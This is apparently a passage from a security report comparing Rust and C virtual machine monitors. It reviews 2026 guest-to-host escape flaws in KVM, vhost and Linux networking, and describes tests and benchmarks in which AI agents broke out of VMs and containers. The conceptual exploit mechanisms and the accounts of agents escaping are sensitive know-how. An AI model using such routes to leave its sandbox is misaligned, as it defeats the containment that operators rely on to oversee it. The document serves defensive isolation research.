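The first flaw let a container user change the guest's system files and gain administrator rights throughout the guest. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-24834* traces this to an interaction between components. Kata intended the guest's system disk to be read-only, but the guest kernel's driver did not mark it that way. Cloud Hypervisor accepted the changes but kept them in a private copy in memory that disappeared on restart, so the host's file stayed intact. An attacker could escape the container this way, but not the virtual machine. The flaw matters to anyone relying on the container for isolation, but not under a threat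 model that already assumes the attacker controls the whole guest.

The second flaw allowed a guest to take over the host. Kata used a helper program on the host to share files with the guest. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers package* describes a configuration in which this helper ran as root, with its sandbox and system-call filter turned off. An attacker with administrator rights in the guest could send requests directly to the helper and gain administrator rights on the host. Those who found the flaw confirmed it with QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor, so a memory-safe monitor gave no protection against it.

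MIT's lecture notes call a block device a stronger boundary than a shared directory because of this kind of risk. GitLab also lists a Kata flaw in which the default configuration let people who create containers pass their own arguments to the same helper, again leading to an escape.

### Where the flaws cluster

All three memory errors in the monitors themselves were in virtio code. Two arose where the monitor handles queues and descriptors that the guest controls, and the third where it shares a buffer with the kernel. Unsafe code is hardest to avoid in these places, so Rust's rules would lead one to expect this pattern. However, there are only three cases, and researchers may look hardest at virtio.

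The logic bugs involve files and privileges. A monitor guessed a disk's format, the jailer followed a link while running as an administrator, and Kata ran a helper with more privileges than it needed. These programs normally open files and set permissions, so misdirecting them may be all an attacker needs to do.

So far, memory errors do not make up a clearly smaller share of flaws in Rust monitors than in QEMU. They account for three of the eight CVEs for Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor (38%), or four (50%) if the older Cloud Hypervisor flaw is also a memory error. In Pan and colleagues' count for QEMU, the share is 44% to 50%. With only eight flaws in the Rust monitors, the comparison is very weak. If three are memory errors, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 9% to 76%.

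Firecracker also shows no clear advantage over QEMU in flaws per line of code. It has had two out-of-bounds writes that guests could trigger and now has about 85,000 lines of code, which gives about 24 flaws per million lines. QEMU had 50 memory-corrupting flaws from 2019 to 2024 in 1.4 to 2 million lines, or 25 to 36 per million. Because Firecracker's figure rests on only two flaws, its true rate could be anywhere between about 3 and 85 per million.

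The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Firecracker, because many of QEMU's lines are for hardware that few guests use, and because an AI model found one of Firecracker's two flaws in 2026, after the period that the QEMU count covers. Still, these figures don't show the enormous advantage that Rust appears to have in Android, and they are consistent with the suspicion that Firecracker's small size explains much of its good record.

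The absolute numbers matter more to an operator, because a guest can attack only the flaws that exist. The two Rust monitors together have eight CVEs, far fewer than QEMU's 134 in six years. The operator benefits whether the difference comes from the language, the short device list or less searching by researchers, but only the first two would protect against a determined new attacker.

### Flaws missing from the advisories

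An advisory exists only if somebody found a flaw, reported it and decided to publish it. libkrun, another Rust monitor, has no published CVEs, but *AI Code Sandboxes* does not rank it on that basis. The project has about 72,000 lines of Rust, not much less than Firecracker, but it has no fuzzer of its own and only about 2,100 GitHub followers, compared with Firecracker's 34,200. The paper concludes that libkrun most likely has no published CVEs because nobody has searched it thoroughly.

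Developers also fix some flaws with little publicity. antiTree calls the change that fixed the ARM jailer flaw "a quiet patch". Other flaws remain secret while developers work on them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, and to its knowledge developers had patched 629. It withholds each project's name until the disclosure period ends, so the undisclosed flaws could include more in monitors.

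Even published flaws can be hard to find. Cloud Hypervisor published its advisory for the use-after-free on 14 May 2026, but the OSV and NVD records did not appear until 9 June, and NVD marked its record as a low priority for further analysis. *AI Code Sandboxes* reports that OSV searches for Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun returned no results. Flaws in shared libraries are even harder to track, so the table, which lists only one, probably undercounts them.

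Severity scores are a poor way to compare the flaws that remain. CVE-2026-27211 is scored 7.2 in GitHub's advisory database and 9.1 in the official CVE record. The scores differ only in whether the attacker is classed as local or as coming over a network, and a guest attacking its own host is not clearly either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology rates the Kata flaw that stayed inside the guest 9.3, while GitHub rates it 5.2.

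Advisories also do not show which versions people are running. In the recent Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor cases, the developers released a fix on the same day as the advisory. But *AI Code Sandboxes* found that in May 2026 arrakis still used Cloud Hypervisor 44.0 and had not changed versions since February 2025. That version has both the use-after-free and the disk-format flaw, and arrakis ran the monitor as root.

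## Escapes through the Linux kernel under the monitor

Replacing that copy of Cloud Hypervisor with a current one would remove both flaws, but the operator would still depend on the host's Linux kernel, nearly all of which is written in C. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* puts Linux 7.4 at nearly 42 million lines. Much of that code supports hardware that a given server doesn't have, so a guest can attack far less than the total. But the host kernel code that ran in Anjali and colleagues' Firecracker tests was still about as long as Firecracker itself.

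Guests reach the host kernel by two main routes. The first is KVM, which handles exits, maintains the tables that confine the guest's memory and provides interrupt controllers, often without involving the monitor. The second is through the monitor. When a guest sends a network packet, the monitor checks that the packet's buffer lies in guest memory and passes the contents to the host kernel, which routes the packet and may filter, split or rewrite it. Disk requests reach the host's file system and disk driver in much the same way. A Rust monitor can therefore handle a request correctly and still pass on input that triggers a kernel bug.

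In 2026 researchers published seven flaws that let a guest attack its host through this code. In the table, the attacker is assumed to have root in the guest. A "standard" Firecracker guest here has a network card and the usual few devices, but cannot run its own virtual machines (nested virtualization).

| Flaw and month (2026) | Part of the kernel | Kind of bug | Needs nested virtualization? | Other preconditions | Demonstrated effect | Could reach a standard Firecracker guest's host? |
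|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape, CVE-2026-46316 (June) | KVM's virtual interrupt controller | Race condition | None reported | ARM64 host | Commands run with host kernel privileges | Possibly, on ARM64 |
| Januscape, CVE-2026-53359 (July) | KVM's shadow page tables | Use-after-free | Yes | Intel or AMD host | Host crash; takeover in an unreleased exploit | No |
| Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561 (August) | KVM's shadow page tables | Use-after-free | Yes | AMD host, or Intel with certain features exposed | Root on a test host | No |
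| CVE-2026-89775 (September) | KVM's nested virtualization on ARM64 | Freed memory left within the guest's reach | Yes | Recent hardware and an experimental mode | No public exploit; the researcher reports an escape | No |
| Vghost, CVE-2026-74580 (October) | vhost | Skipped check, then out-of-bounds write | No | Virtual IOMMU and a particular vhost mode | Control of the host's QEMU process | No |
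| PwnEscape, CVE-2026-99999 (October) | IPv4 networking | Missing check, then invalid memory access | No | A virtio network card | Host memory read in production; takeover in a laboratory | Yes |
| CVE-2026-99312 (November) | KVM's nested virtualization on AMD | Pointer to freed memory | Yes | AMD host | 127 GB of host memory read in production; writes in a laboratory | No |

The same researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, reported the first four, so the concentration in KVM partly reflects what he chose to study.

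### Four flaws behind one setting

The processor normally translates a guest's memory addresses itself, using a table that KVM fills in. With nested virtualization, the outer guest keeps another such table for the inner guest, and the processor cannot do the extra translation. KVM therefore merges the two tables into a shadow page table, which it must update whenever the outer guest changes its own table. An attacker who controls the outer guest can thus control the inputs to some of KVM's most intricate code. According to the security news site The Hacker News (2026), nested virtualization makes KVM use this older code even on hosts whose hardware normally makes it unnecessary.

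The Januscape bug was in KVM for about 16 years before a one-line addition fixed it. KVM saves work by reusing the pages that hold its tables. It looked for a page with the right memory address but did not check that the page was of the right type, so it sometimes picked the wrong one and corrupted its own records. The kernel usually detects the damage and shuts down, which also stops every guest on the host. In rarer cases, the kernel frees a page and later writes to it.

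Kim's public demonstration only crashes the host. He says a second exploit, which he has withheld, runs code as root. The $250,000 payment reported in Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) is good reason to believe him, because it is the most that Google's KVM bounty programme offers for a full escape. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known real-world attacks using the flaw as of early July.

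A month later Kim published Zapscape, another use-after-free in the same part of KVM. KVM checked that a table was still valid, then reclaimed memory to make room. Reclaiming memory could invalidate that table, but KVM kept using it. This time the public exploit creates a file owned by root on the host. According to The Hacker News, Kim cautioned that an attacker would have to adapt it to a cloud provider's kernel and memory configuration.

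The ARM64 flaw probably exposed few operators, because nested virtualization on ARM64 is experimental and operators have to switch it on when the host starts. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) describes a size calculation that could produce zero, which caused KVM to skip clearing old entries from the processor's cache of address translations. The guest could then keep reading and writing a page of memory that the host had freed.

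CVE-2026-99312 had the largest demonstrated effect in a live cloud. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), Oren Yomtov of the security firm Terra Security found that a certain reset of the inner guest left the processor with a pointer to a translation table that KVM had already freed. If the guest gained control of the freed memory, it could put its own table there, and the processor would follow that table to any part of the host's memory. The researchers read about 127 GB of the host's memory from a virtual machine rented from DigitalOcean, a cloud provider. They tested writing only on their own server, where the guest changed 32 bytes in the host kernel's memory.

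Developers introduced this flaw in 2022 when they fixed a different security bug in nested virtualization and failed to restore one pointer. The kernel's CVE team scores the flaw 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat's preliminary score is 5.6, based on the assumption that an attacker could only disrupt service, which seems inconsistent with what happened at DigitalOcean.

Withholding nested virtualization from guests closes all four routes. Ubuntu tells cloud customers that Januscape does not affect them if their provider does not allow nested virtualization. VirtFusion's *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)* warns that current kernels enable it by default on both Intel and AMD. A monitor can still hide the feature from its guests, so the default alone does not expose a Firecracker host. An operator should check both the kernel setting and the monitor's configuration. Some customers need nested virtualization, for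 example to let an AI agent build and test virtual machine images.

### Two flaws that depend on the monitor's choices

ITScape was the first publicly demonstrated escape through KVM on ARM64. It lets a guest run commands with the host kernel's privileges, according to VPN Central's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability*. The flaw is a race condition in the interrupt controller, which KVM provides even to Firecracker guests. Whether a Firecracker guest could trigger it probably depends on which of the controller's features the monitor turns on.

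Nanos (2026), in *When the bug is real but the path isn't*, uses ITScape to argue for minimal runtimes, which may not expose the vulnerable path. Nanos is a co-founder of NOFire, which published the argument. The argument is good where the host withholds the feature, but it fails against an attacker who controls the guest's kernel if the protection comes from the guest's own software never using the feature.

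Vghost is a flaw in vhost, the kernel's own code for virtio queues. The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) explains that vhost stored the result of a check on a queue's memory but did not discard it when the queue's address or size changed. Firecracker's PCI flaw appears to have come from much the same mistake, in Rust rather than C.

Tencent's researchers used Vghost to make the host kernel write outside its bounds into the QEMU process and take control of it. Because the kernel makes the out-of-bounds write, a monitor written in Rust would have been no better protected. The attack needs a virtual IOMMU, which Firecracker lacks. Cloud Hypervisor emulates one, but Tencent demonstrated the attack only against QEMU.

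### How PwnEscape got past Firecracker

Network packets carry a checksum that lets the receiver detect damage. Virtio lets the guest leave the checksum blank and tell the host where in the packet to calculate and write it, which saves the guest the work. Yibelo, of the security firm pwn.ai, points out in *PwnEscape* that the host later relies on these positions when it writes to its own copy of the packet. Yibelo found the flaw while taking part in a challenge set by Vercel.

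According to *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), by the developers of the AlmaLinux distribution, the kernel did not compare the numbers with the packet's IPv4 header, which comes at the front and gives the packet's addresses and the header's own length. A hostile guest could therefore make the kernel write the checksum over a header the kernel had already read and acted on. In Yibelo's example, a later step then treated a 20-byte header as 60 bytes long.

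Yibelo showed three consequences, some with stronger evidence than others. The first was a leak of host memory, which he demonstrated against Vercel's production sandboxes and which Vercel confirmed. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that each packet could leak about 32 bytes, and that the leak could continue for as long as the guest kept sending packets. A million packets would leak about 32 MB, although much of it might be repetitive or worthless. But 32 bytes can hold a 256-bit encryption key, and leaked kernel addresses can help an attacker exploit other bugs. Vercel said that nobody in the challenge had shown access to a customer's files, secrets or application data.

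The other two consequences were a host crash and a complete takeover, both on Yibelo's own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. He stressed that the takeover was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment". AlmaLinux says his test machines included Firecracker hosts, and iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* covered a follow-up demonstration in November. A takeover of an unpatched production host therefore seems plausible, but no one has demonstrated one.

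The host kernel, running with full privileges, did the damage while handling a packet that Firecracker was supposed to pass on. Firecracker's jailer, unprivileged account and system-call filter did not stop the attack because they restrict the monitor's process, which the attacker never needed to control. Firecracker had no bug for the attacker to exploit, and Yibelo found no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandbox.

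A monitor could in principle have blocked the attack by checking the guest's numbers or by refusing to offer the checksum feature, with some loss of speed. But memory safety gives a programmer no reason to do either, because passing on two numbers doesn't harm the monitor's own memory.

The flaw came from two changes to Linux, in 2008 and 2010. Yibelo's team found it within three days, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis while people directed the search and tested the results. Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote the fix, which adds the missing check at five places in the networking code. He called it "a defence in depth measure", rather than a fuller check when packets enter the kernel.

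### The limit on what a Rust monitor can deliver

The PwnEscape flaw is older than Firecracker, so guests could exploit it on hosts that used the affected networking path from Firecracker's release in 2018 until operators installed the fix in late 2026. Even a bug-free monitor would not have stopped an attacker who knew about the flaw. This is the strongest evidence that the kernel limits the isolation a Rust monitor can provide.

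The published exploits follow the same pattern. As of May 2026, *AI Code Sandboxes* reported no known complete exploit for either of the year's guest-triggered memory errors in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor. Kim has since published exploits that take over a host through KVM, and Yomtov read about 127 GB of a production server's memory. Some of the difference between the monitors and KVM must come from where people looked, since Google's reward of up to $250,000 for a KVM escape gives researchers a strong reason to study KVM.

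Most kernel flaws, however, do not let a guest escape. In May 2026 Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that give ordinary users root on most Linux distributions. *Dirty Frag*, by ShivamNayak11, describes a test by declaw.ai, a company that sells Firecracker sandboxes for AI agents. The company ran the exploit on a deliberately unpatched kernel and found that the isolation held. Although the vendor was testing its own product, one would expect this result, because the exploit attacks the kernel that serves the program's system calls, which in a virtual machine is the guest's own kernel. An attacker who had already taken control of the monitor could try the same exploit on the host.

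Withholding nested virtualization and virtual IOMMUs from guests would have blocked five of the seven flaws, leaving PwnEscape and perhaps ITScape. An operator can make this configuration change in an afternoon, whereas rewriting the kernel in another language would take many years.

Kernel fixes are more disruptive to install than monitor fixes. A sandbox service can start each new microVM with an updated monitor and let the old ones finish. To update the kernel, the operator normally has to move or stop every guest and restart the host, as VirtFusion's instructions for Zapscape require. DigitalOcean avoided this for CVE-2026-99312 with a live patch, which changes the kernel while it runs. On the day Zapscape became public, Debian still listed the kernels in its three main releases as vulnerable.

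### What Rust would have changed

PwnEscape relied on a missing check and the memory access that the check should have prevented. Rust would not have added the check. The misplaced checksum was written inside the packet's buffer, to bytes the kernel was allowed to change, and Rust's compiler does not distinguish the header from the rest of the packet.

The borrow checker would have rejected the code if the kernel had kept a reference to the header during the write. But networking code often reads a header field and reads it again later without holding a reference in between, so the borrowing rules allow a write between the two reads. Checking and using a single copy of the length is safer, as it is with a descriptor in guest memory. Rust can help enforce this if the programmer defines a type that only the checking code can create and writes the functions that use the length to require it.

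Rust would probably have done more to prevent the invalid memory access. Taking a 60-byte header slice from a shorter packet would have failed a bounds check, which should have stopped both the leak and the writes into kernel memory. But if the slice also covered spare space after the packet, the check would pass and the code might still send out old data. Developers might also have bypassed the check, since they are likely to use raw pointers and unsafe Rust in fast networking code.

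A failed check also does more damage in the kernel than in a monitor. A monitor that panics usually takes down only its own virtual machine, but a kernel panic can take down the host and every guest on it. Unless the programmer had made the kernel drop the bad packet, Rust might only have turned a takeover into an outage for every customer on the machine.

Rust would be less likely to prevent the KVM flaws than the term "use-after-free" suggests. In CVE-2026-99312, the pointer to freed memory was in a structure that the processor reads. Rust code would have to give the processor that address as a plain number, so the borrow checker would not track the processor's use of the memory. In the ARM64 flaw, the outdated address was in the processor's cache. A well-designed wrapper might ensure that a table outlives the virtual processor using it, but in both cases the programmers left out a step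 in managing the hardware, and a wrapper's author could leave it out too.

Januscape and Zapscape are better candidates for prevention by Rust, because KVM corrupted records that it kept in ordinary memory. Safe Rust would have prevented the final write to freed memory, if KVM could manage those records in safe Rust. As with PwnEscape, the missing check in Vghost was a logic error, and a bounds check at the moment of access would have limited the harm. Whether safe Rust would have prevented ITScape depends on the kind of race, since safe Rust rules out data races but allows other race conditions.

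### Rust code inside Linux

Linux first accepted Rust in version 6.1, released in December 2022, and three years later its maintainers agreed that Rust was no longer an experiment. Early Rust code in the kernel was mostly drivers, including some for network chips and a new version of Binder, which Android apps use to exchange messages. The 2026 escapes relied on flaws in KVM, vhost and the IPv4 code, all of which were still written in C when developers fixed the flaws. A Rust driver for a network chip does not change how the kernel processes a packet's header.

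CVE-2025-68260, published in December 2025, was the first CVE for Rust code in Linux and concerned a bug in Binder. The code removed an item from a linked list in an `unsafe` block. The justification, given in a comment, was that the item could only be in its owner's list or in no list. But other Binder code moved items to a temporary list and released the lock that protected them. Two threads could then change the same links at once, which corrupted memory and crashed the kernel.

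Guests on a cloud server have no route to Binder, so the flaw did not threaten virtual machines, but it is relevant to proposals for a Rust version of KVM. In Zapscape, KVM could attach the same link to two lists and then free the page that contained it. Kernel programmers use such linked lists everywhere, and Rust's ownership rules do not suit them well because several parts of the program need to change the same item. A Rust version of KVM might therefore need unsafe code for the kind of bookkeeping that failed in Zapscape. One CVE is little evidence of how often such mistakes would occur, and Android's record suggests that they would be much rarer than in C.

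That record is the main argument for using memory-safe languages in the kernel next. Most of the seven flaws involved invalid memory access at some stage, and they were in code that runs with full privileges, where preventing memory errors matters most. Every monitor that runs on Linux would benefit from a safer kernel, including those written in C.

The main difficulty is the age of the code. Google found with Android that vulnerabilities fall quickly once developers write new code in a memory-safe language, even if they leave the old code alone. That policy would have done little to prevent these kernel flaws. PwnEscape dates from 2008 to 2010, Januscape from 2010 and Zapscape from about 2020, while Vghost resulted from two changes, made in 2017 and 2020. Of the six flaws with a known starting date, only the ARM64 one is clearly newer than Rust's arrival in Linux. The patch that introduced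 CVE-2026-99312 changed existing C code, so developers would have written it in C anyway.

To prevent flaws like these, developers would have to rewrite mature code that many companies depend on, and would introduce some new logic bugs. A sensible place to start would be the parts that guests can reach most directly, such as KVM's page tables and the code that accepts virtio packets. Rewriting all the networking code would be a far larger job. Another approach is to make the privileged core small enough to prove correct.

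### Proposals to remove the shared kernel

Some vendors want to remove the shared layers rather than improve them. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* argues that a small attack surface was a good defence while human attention was scarce, but that AI can now examine 50,000 lines of Rust in hours. On this view, attackers will find the bugs in any monitor faster than developers can fix them, so systems should have no monitor, no emulated devices and no shared kernel.

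Edera sells a product built this way. It uses Xen, a hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware, and gives each workload its own kernel. A Rust program on the host exchanges structured messages with the guest through shared memory instead of imitating a disk or network card. In its own comparison of isolation products, Edera gives its design the only A and Firecracker a B+.

PwnEscape supports part of Edera's argument, despite the commercial interest behind it. Firecracker's developers had kept their code small, but their guests still shared a large networking system, in which an AI-assisted team found a flaw in three days. CVE-2026-99312 also supports Edera's comparison of patching to a treadmill, because a fix for one flaw created another.

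Edera's reasoning makes a better case against sharing a Linux kernel than against using a small monitor. If AI can fully explore 50,000 lines in hours, the monitor's developers can run the same search before each release, and they have a realistic chance of finishing because the program is small. Finishing is much harder for a kernel that grows with every version.

A host without emulated devices must still handle hostile input. Edera's host program has to read messages from memory that the guest controls, and Edera says its design might have bugs in how it handles that shared memory. A workload that uses the internet must also get its packets to a physical network card. If a Linux system on the host carries them, bugs in that system's networking code could still matter. Yibelo says that PwnEscape worked in many hypervisor environments besides KVM.

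Edera acknowledges several drawbacks of its approach. Xen is written in C and has had real vulnerabilities in its memory management and in the mechanisms guests use to share memory and send signals. KVM has better support for hardware that encrypts a guest's memory to protect it from the host. Edera's product has also been used much less in production than Firecracker, although the company reports that a 2025 audit by the security firm Trail of Bits found no high- or medium-severity flaws in the boundary between guest and host. Edera is now adding a KVM version because some customers need one, but it says this version will not offer the same security as the Xen version.

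## Tests in which hackers and AI agents tried to escape

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an experiment that the security firm ran in August 2026. The firm, which had also audited Edera's product, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, and asked it to break out of an ordinary virtual machine. The guest ran on QEMU and KVM, on a tester's own Linux computer with an AMD processor. The instructions presented the task as a contest, which the agent would win by getting out of the guest and reading a "flag", a file on the host whose contents would prove the escape.

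The agent worked largely alone, keeping a log, dropping approaches that failed and writing its own test programs. The tester's main job was to restart the computer whenever the agent froze it. After each success, the tester updated the host's software and let the agent try again.

### Three rounds against QEMU

In the first round, the host computer froze after about an hour. The agent had noticed that the host's kernel still contained Januscape, one of the KVM flaws that nested virtualization exposes, and had written an exploit for it that went wrong when it ran. Trail of Bits counts this as one of three escapes and has no doubt that the exploit would have worked with more revision. But the agent demonstrated only a crash, since it neither read the flag nor took control of the host.

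The tester then installed the latest kernel for Debian 12, an older Linux release that still gets security updates. This time the agent attacked libslirp, a C library that connects QEMU guests to a network. Debian 12 shipped an old version with a published vulnerability. The agent combined that vulnerability with another bug, which libslirp's developers had fixed without assigning a CVE, and could then read and write memory on the host. Vulnerability counts exclude such bugs, but an attacker can find them by reading the developers' changes.

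For the last round, the tester built the newest QEMU and libslirp from source and left out every feature the guest did not need. The agent worked for about 12 hours. It tried to exploit a known flaw in a printing service on the host, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program may open, blocked the attack. It also tried to read host memory through flaws in the processor, but this was too unreliable. Finally, it searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and their libraries, and combined four flaws into a reliable escape. Three of the flaws were previously unknown. Linux developers had already fixed the fourth, but the fix had not reached Debian's kernel because nobody had recognised the bug as a security problem.

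### Which of the flaws Rust would have removed

All four flaws were in C code, but only one was a memory error in the software that a Rust monitor would replace.

| Component | Kind of bug | Would safe Rust in the monitor stop it? | Does Firecracker have this component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU, support code for the interrupt controller | Missing check, which exposed a protected area of the guest's memory | No | No |
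| KVM, shadow page tables | Outdated record of a page that the guest had changed | No | Yes |
| KVM, shadow page tables | Outdated record, which gave the guest write access to host memory | No | Yes |
| libslirp | Copy past the end of a packet | Yes, if the network library was also in Rust | No |

A monitor written in safe Rust with the same devices would have removed one of the four flaws, and Firecracker's short device list would have removed two. The agent might have found other flaws to use in place of any of them.

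The KVM flaws matter most because they gave the guest write access to 2 MiB of the host's memory, and the agent used that access to alter QEMU's data. Rust does not protect a program's data against writes from outside the program, so a Rust monitor's data would have been just as exposed as QEMU's. In *Firecracker VM Escape*, Yibelo reports taking over a running Firecracker process in a similar way, using host-memory access gained through PwnEscape.

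Nested virtualization probably mattered more than the monitor's language in this round. Januscape requires nested virtualization, so the guest must have had it at the start. Both KVM flaws in the final escape were in the shadow page tables, which KVM keeps mainly for nested guests. Turning nested virtualization off might have blocked the escape without any change to QEMU.

Rust would have helped most against the libslirp attack on Debian's packages. Trail of Bits does not classify the two bugs, but together they let a guest read and write memory freely, so they are very likely memory errors. A networking library in safe Rust would probably have crashed or returned an error instead of letting the guest escape.

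The agent also found four flaws that it did not use. One was in the printing service. Another, in QEMU's display code, let the guest write 1,024 bytes into a 96-byte buffer, but the agent could not reach it because the tester had started the guest without a display. A third made libslirp accept extra data after a packet's declared end, and the fourth made QEMU leave disk or network requests active after a queue reset. In all, the agent found five flaws in QEMU and libslirp during the last round, of which two or three were memory errors. That share is close to the one in Pan and colleagues' count for QEMU, but five flaws are too few to be strong evidence.

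### One failed attempt on Firecracker

The tester also had the agent try to escape from Firecracker. It did not escape, but it froze the computer again through kernel flaws that Linux developers had already fixed in newer versions. Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped with more time, but calls Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target" and recommends it for confining agents. A Rust monitor could not prevent the freeze, which on a shared server would stop every customer's guest.

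The agent's failure to escape Firecracker is encouraging for Firecracker users, but it made only one attempt, so a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from zero to 97.5%. Firecracker's device list and networking code also differed from QEMU's, so the trial cannot isolate Rust's contribution.

The set-up probably made escape easier than it would be in a commercial sandbox. The agent ran outside the guest and logged in to it remotely, because its attacks were likely to crash the guest, which would have ended the test if the agent had been running inside. Trail of Bits accepted that the agent might cheat, since the tester could inspect any final exploit. But knowing the exact kernel version and settings helps even with a genuine exploit, and an agent on the host could look these up, while an attacker inside a real guest would have to work them out. An attacker in a rented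 sandbox also has nobody to restart the server after each failed attempt, and every freeze would alert the operator.

The tester had also switched off Linux's protections against processor flaws, but this probably made little difference to the outcome because the agent's attempt to use such flaws failed. The age of the host's software mattered more. Trail of Bits concludes that an operator should assume an older distribution is vulnerable if it does not get fixes directly from the original developers.

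### Vercel's million-dollar challenge

Vercel ran a test on its production sandboxes from 18 August to 1 September 2026. The test was open to any eligible researcher, with $1 million set aside for rewards. The largest reward for a single report was $50,000, for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Rewards for lesser flaws started at $1,000.

The challenge had two targets. Researchers could try to break out of the Firecracker microVM, reach another customer's sandbox or crash it. They could also try to get past the firewall on the host, for example by contacting a forbidden address or stealing the passwords and keys that the firewall adds to outgoing requests. Vercel excluded attacks that escaped only from the container inside the guest. It also required a live demonstration and would not pay for flaws found only by analysing source code.

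Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer tried something similar with an open-weight AI model without safeguards. The model mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, but did not escape.

According to Yibelo, Vercel's final tally listed only one critical finding, his team's PwnEscape. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) repeats another outlet's report that he received the full $50,000. His team also reported a way past the network restrictions. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a separate flaw in the network filter, found by the security startup AIR, that could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations.

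In two weeks, nobody earned a critical rating for a flaw in Firecracker's own code, but one team got past Firecracker through the kernel. In some ways this is better evidence than the Trail of Bits trial, because the target was a well-maintained production service and the attackers had to work from inside the guest.

The tally is still hard to turn into an estimate of Firecracker's strength without knowing how many people tried, how long they spent and how many of them looked at the monitor. Google's bounty programme pays up to five times as much for a KVM escape, so a researcher who already had one would have had good reason to submit it to Google instead. Under the challenge's rules, a researcher who found an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker but could only use it to crash their own microVM would not have broken any of the boundaries Vercel listed. The tally could therefore have been the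 same even if several people had found memory errors in the monitor.

### How often agents turn known flaws into attacks

Two benchmarks provide the repeated trials that these tests lack, although for different targets. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which an agent must escape from a container. The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford developed it. Each container has one deliberate weakness, such as an excessive privilege or a known kernel flaw, and runs inside a virtual machine so that a successful agent is still confined. The agent knows that it must escape but not what the weakness is.

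The best of the earlier models succeeded in about half of their attempts. They did well at exploiting common configuration mistakes but never solved a task from the two hardest levels. Claude Mythos Preview later solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. Part of that improvement may come from a larger budget, because Marchand and colleagues let the newer models process 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, up from 2.5 million for the earlier ones. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, its own exploits had crashed the sandbox and left it unresponsive.

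Marchand and colleagues also gave two of the earlier models a hint that named the weakness. The hint roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard tasks but barely changed GPT-5's, so how much of the difficulty lies in finding the flaw depends on the model. The models also found four unintended ways out, two of which used default login details left in the virtual machine.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested the next step, turning a known flaw into an attack. For each of 898 real vulnerabilities, the researchers gave an AI agent the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent had two hours to find a way to run code with privileges it should not have. Another AI agent then checked that the attack used the intended flaw.

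Wang and colleagues first switched off standard defences such as address randomization. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. These are the results for the two best models:

| Target | Flaws | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
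| V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's attacks and 83% of GPT-5.5's, so they are clearly not a complete answer. They work for programs in any language, so a C monitor can use them too. Two hours was not enough to show the limit of what Mythos Preview could do. When Wang and colleagues gave it six hours with the defences off, it kept producing new exploits until the end.

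Agents also exploited flaws other than the ones they had been given. With the defences off, Mythos Preview reached the flag in 226 tasks, and in 69 of those it used a different flaw from the intended one. Often it had found a more useful bug nearby while studying the original. A monitor's developers therefore can't assume that a bug is harmless because it is hard to exploit on its own, since it may lead an attacker to a more useful one.

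Neither benchmark measures how strong Rust monitors are. Marchand and colleagues exclude virtual machine escapes, and Wang and colleagues' targets include no monitors or hypervisors. The ordinary programs in ExploitGym are mostly written in C and C++, so the results don't provide a comparison between languages either.

Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit from the out-of-bounds write it found in a memory-safe monitor, but this is little evidence that Rust stopped it, because the model usually failed against C and C++ programs too. With defences on, it exploited only 45 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym, or 5%. The true rate for serious flaws is probably higher, since some of the 898 may be impossible to exploit and the time limit was short.

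SandboxEscapeBench is also relevant to what happens after a guest takes over its monitor, because the attacker is then inside a restricted process on the host's kernel, roughly like an attacker in a container. Firecracker's jail is stricter than most of the benchmark's containers, where the agent had root and far more system calls. But the results give little reason to think an ordinary container around a monitor would hold a capable agent for long.

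### Stronger models since August

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that one run of the company's cyber model had found and confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that give an ordinary user administrator access. Kovacs (2026) adds in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that the agents built working exploits for them for about $1,280 per flaw, and that OpenAI has not released the model. A few months earlier, the best models in ExploitGym had exploited at most 22 of 193 kernel flaws, even though Wang and colleagues had told them where the flaws were. The two tests used different flaws and budgets, but the change is still large enough to matter.

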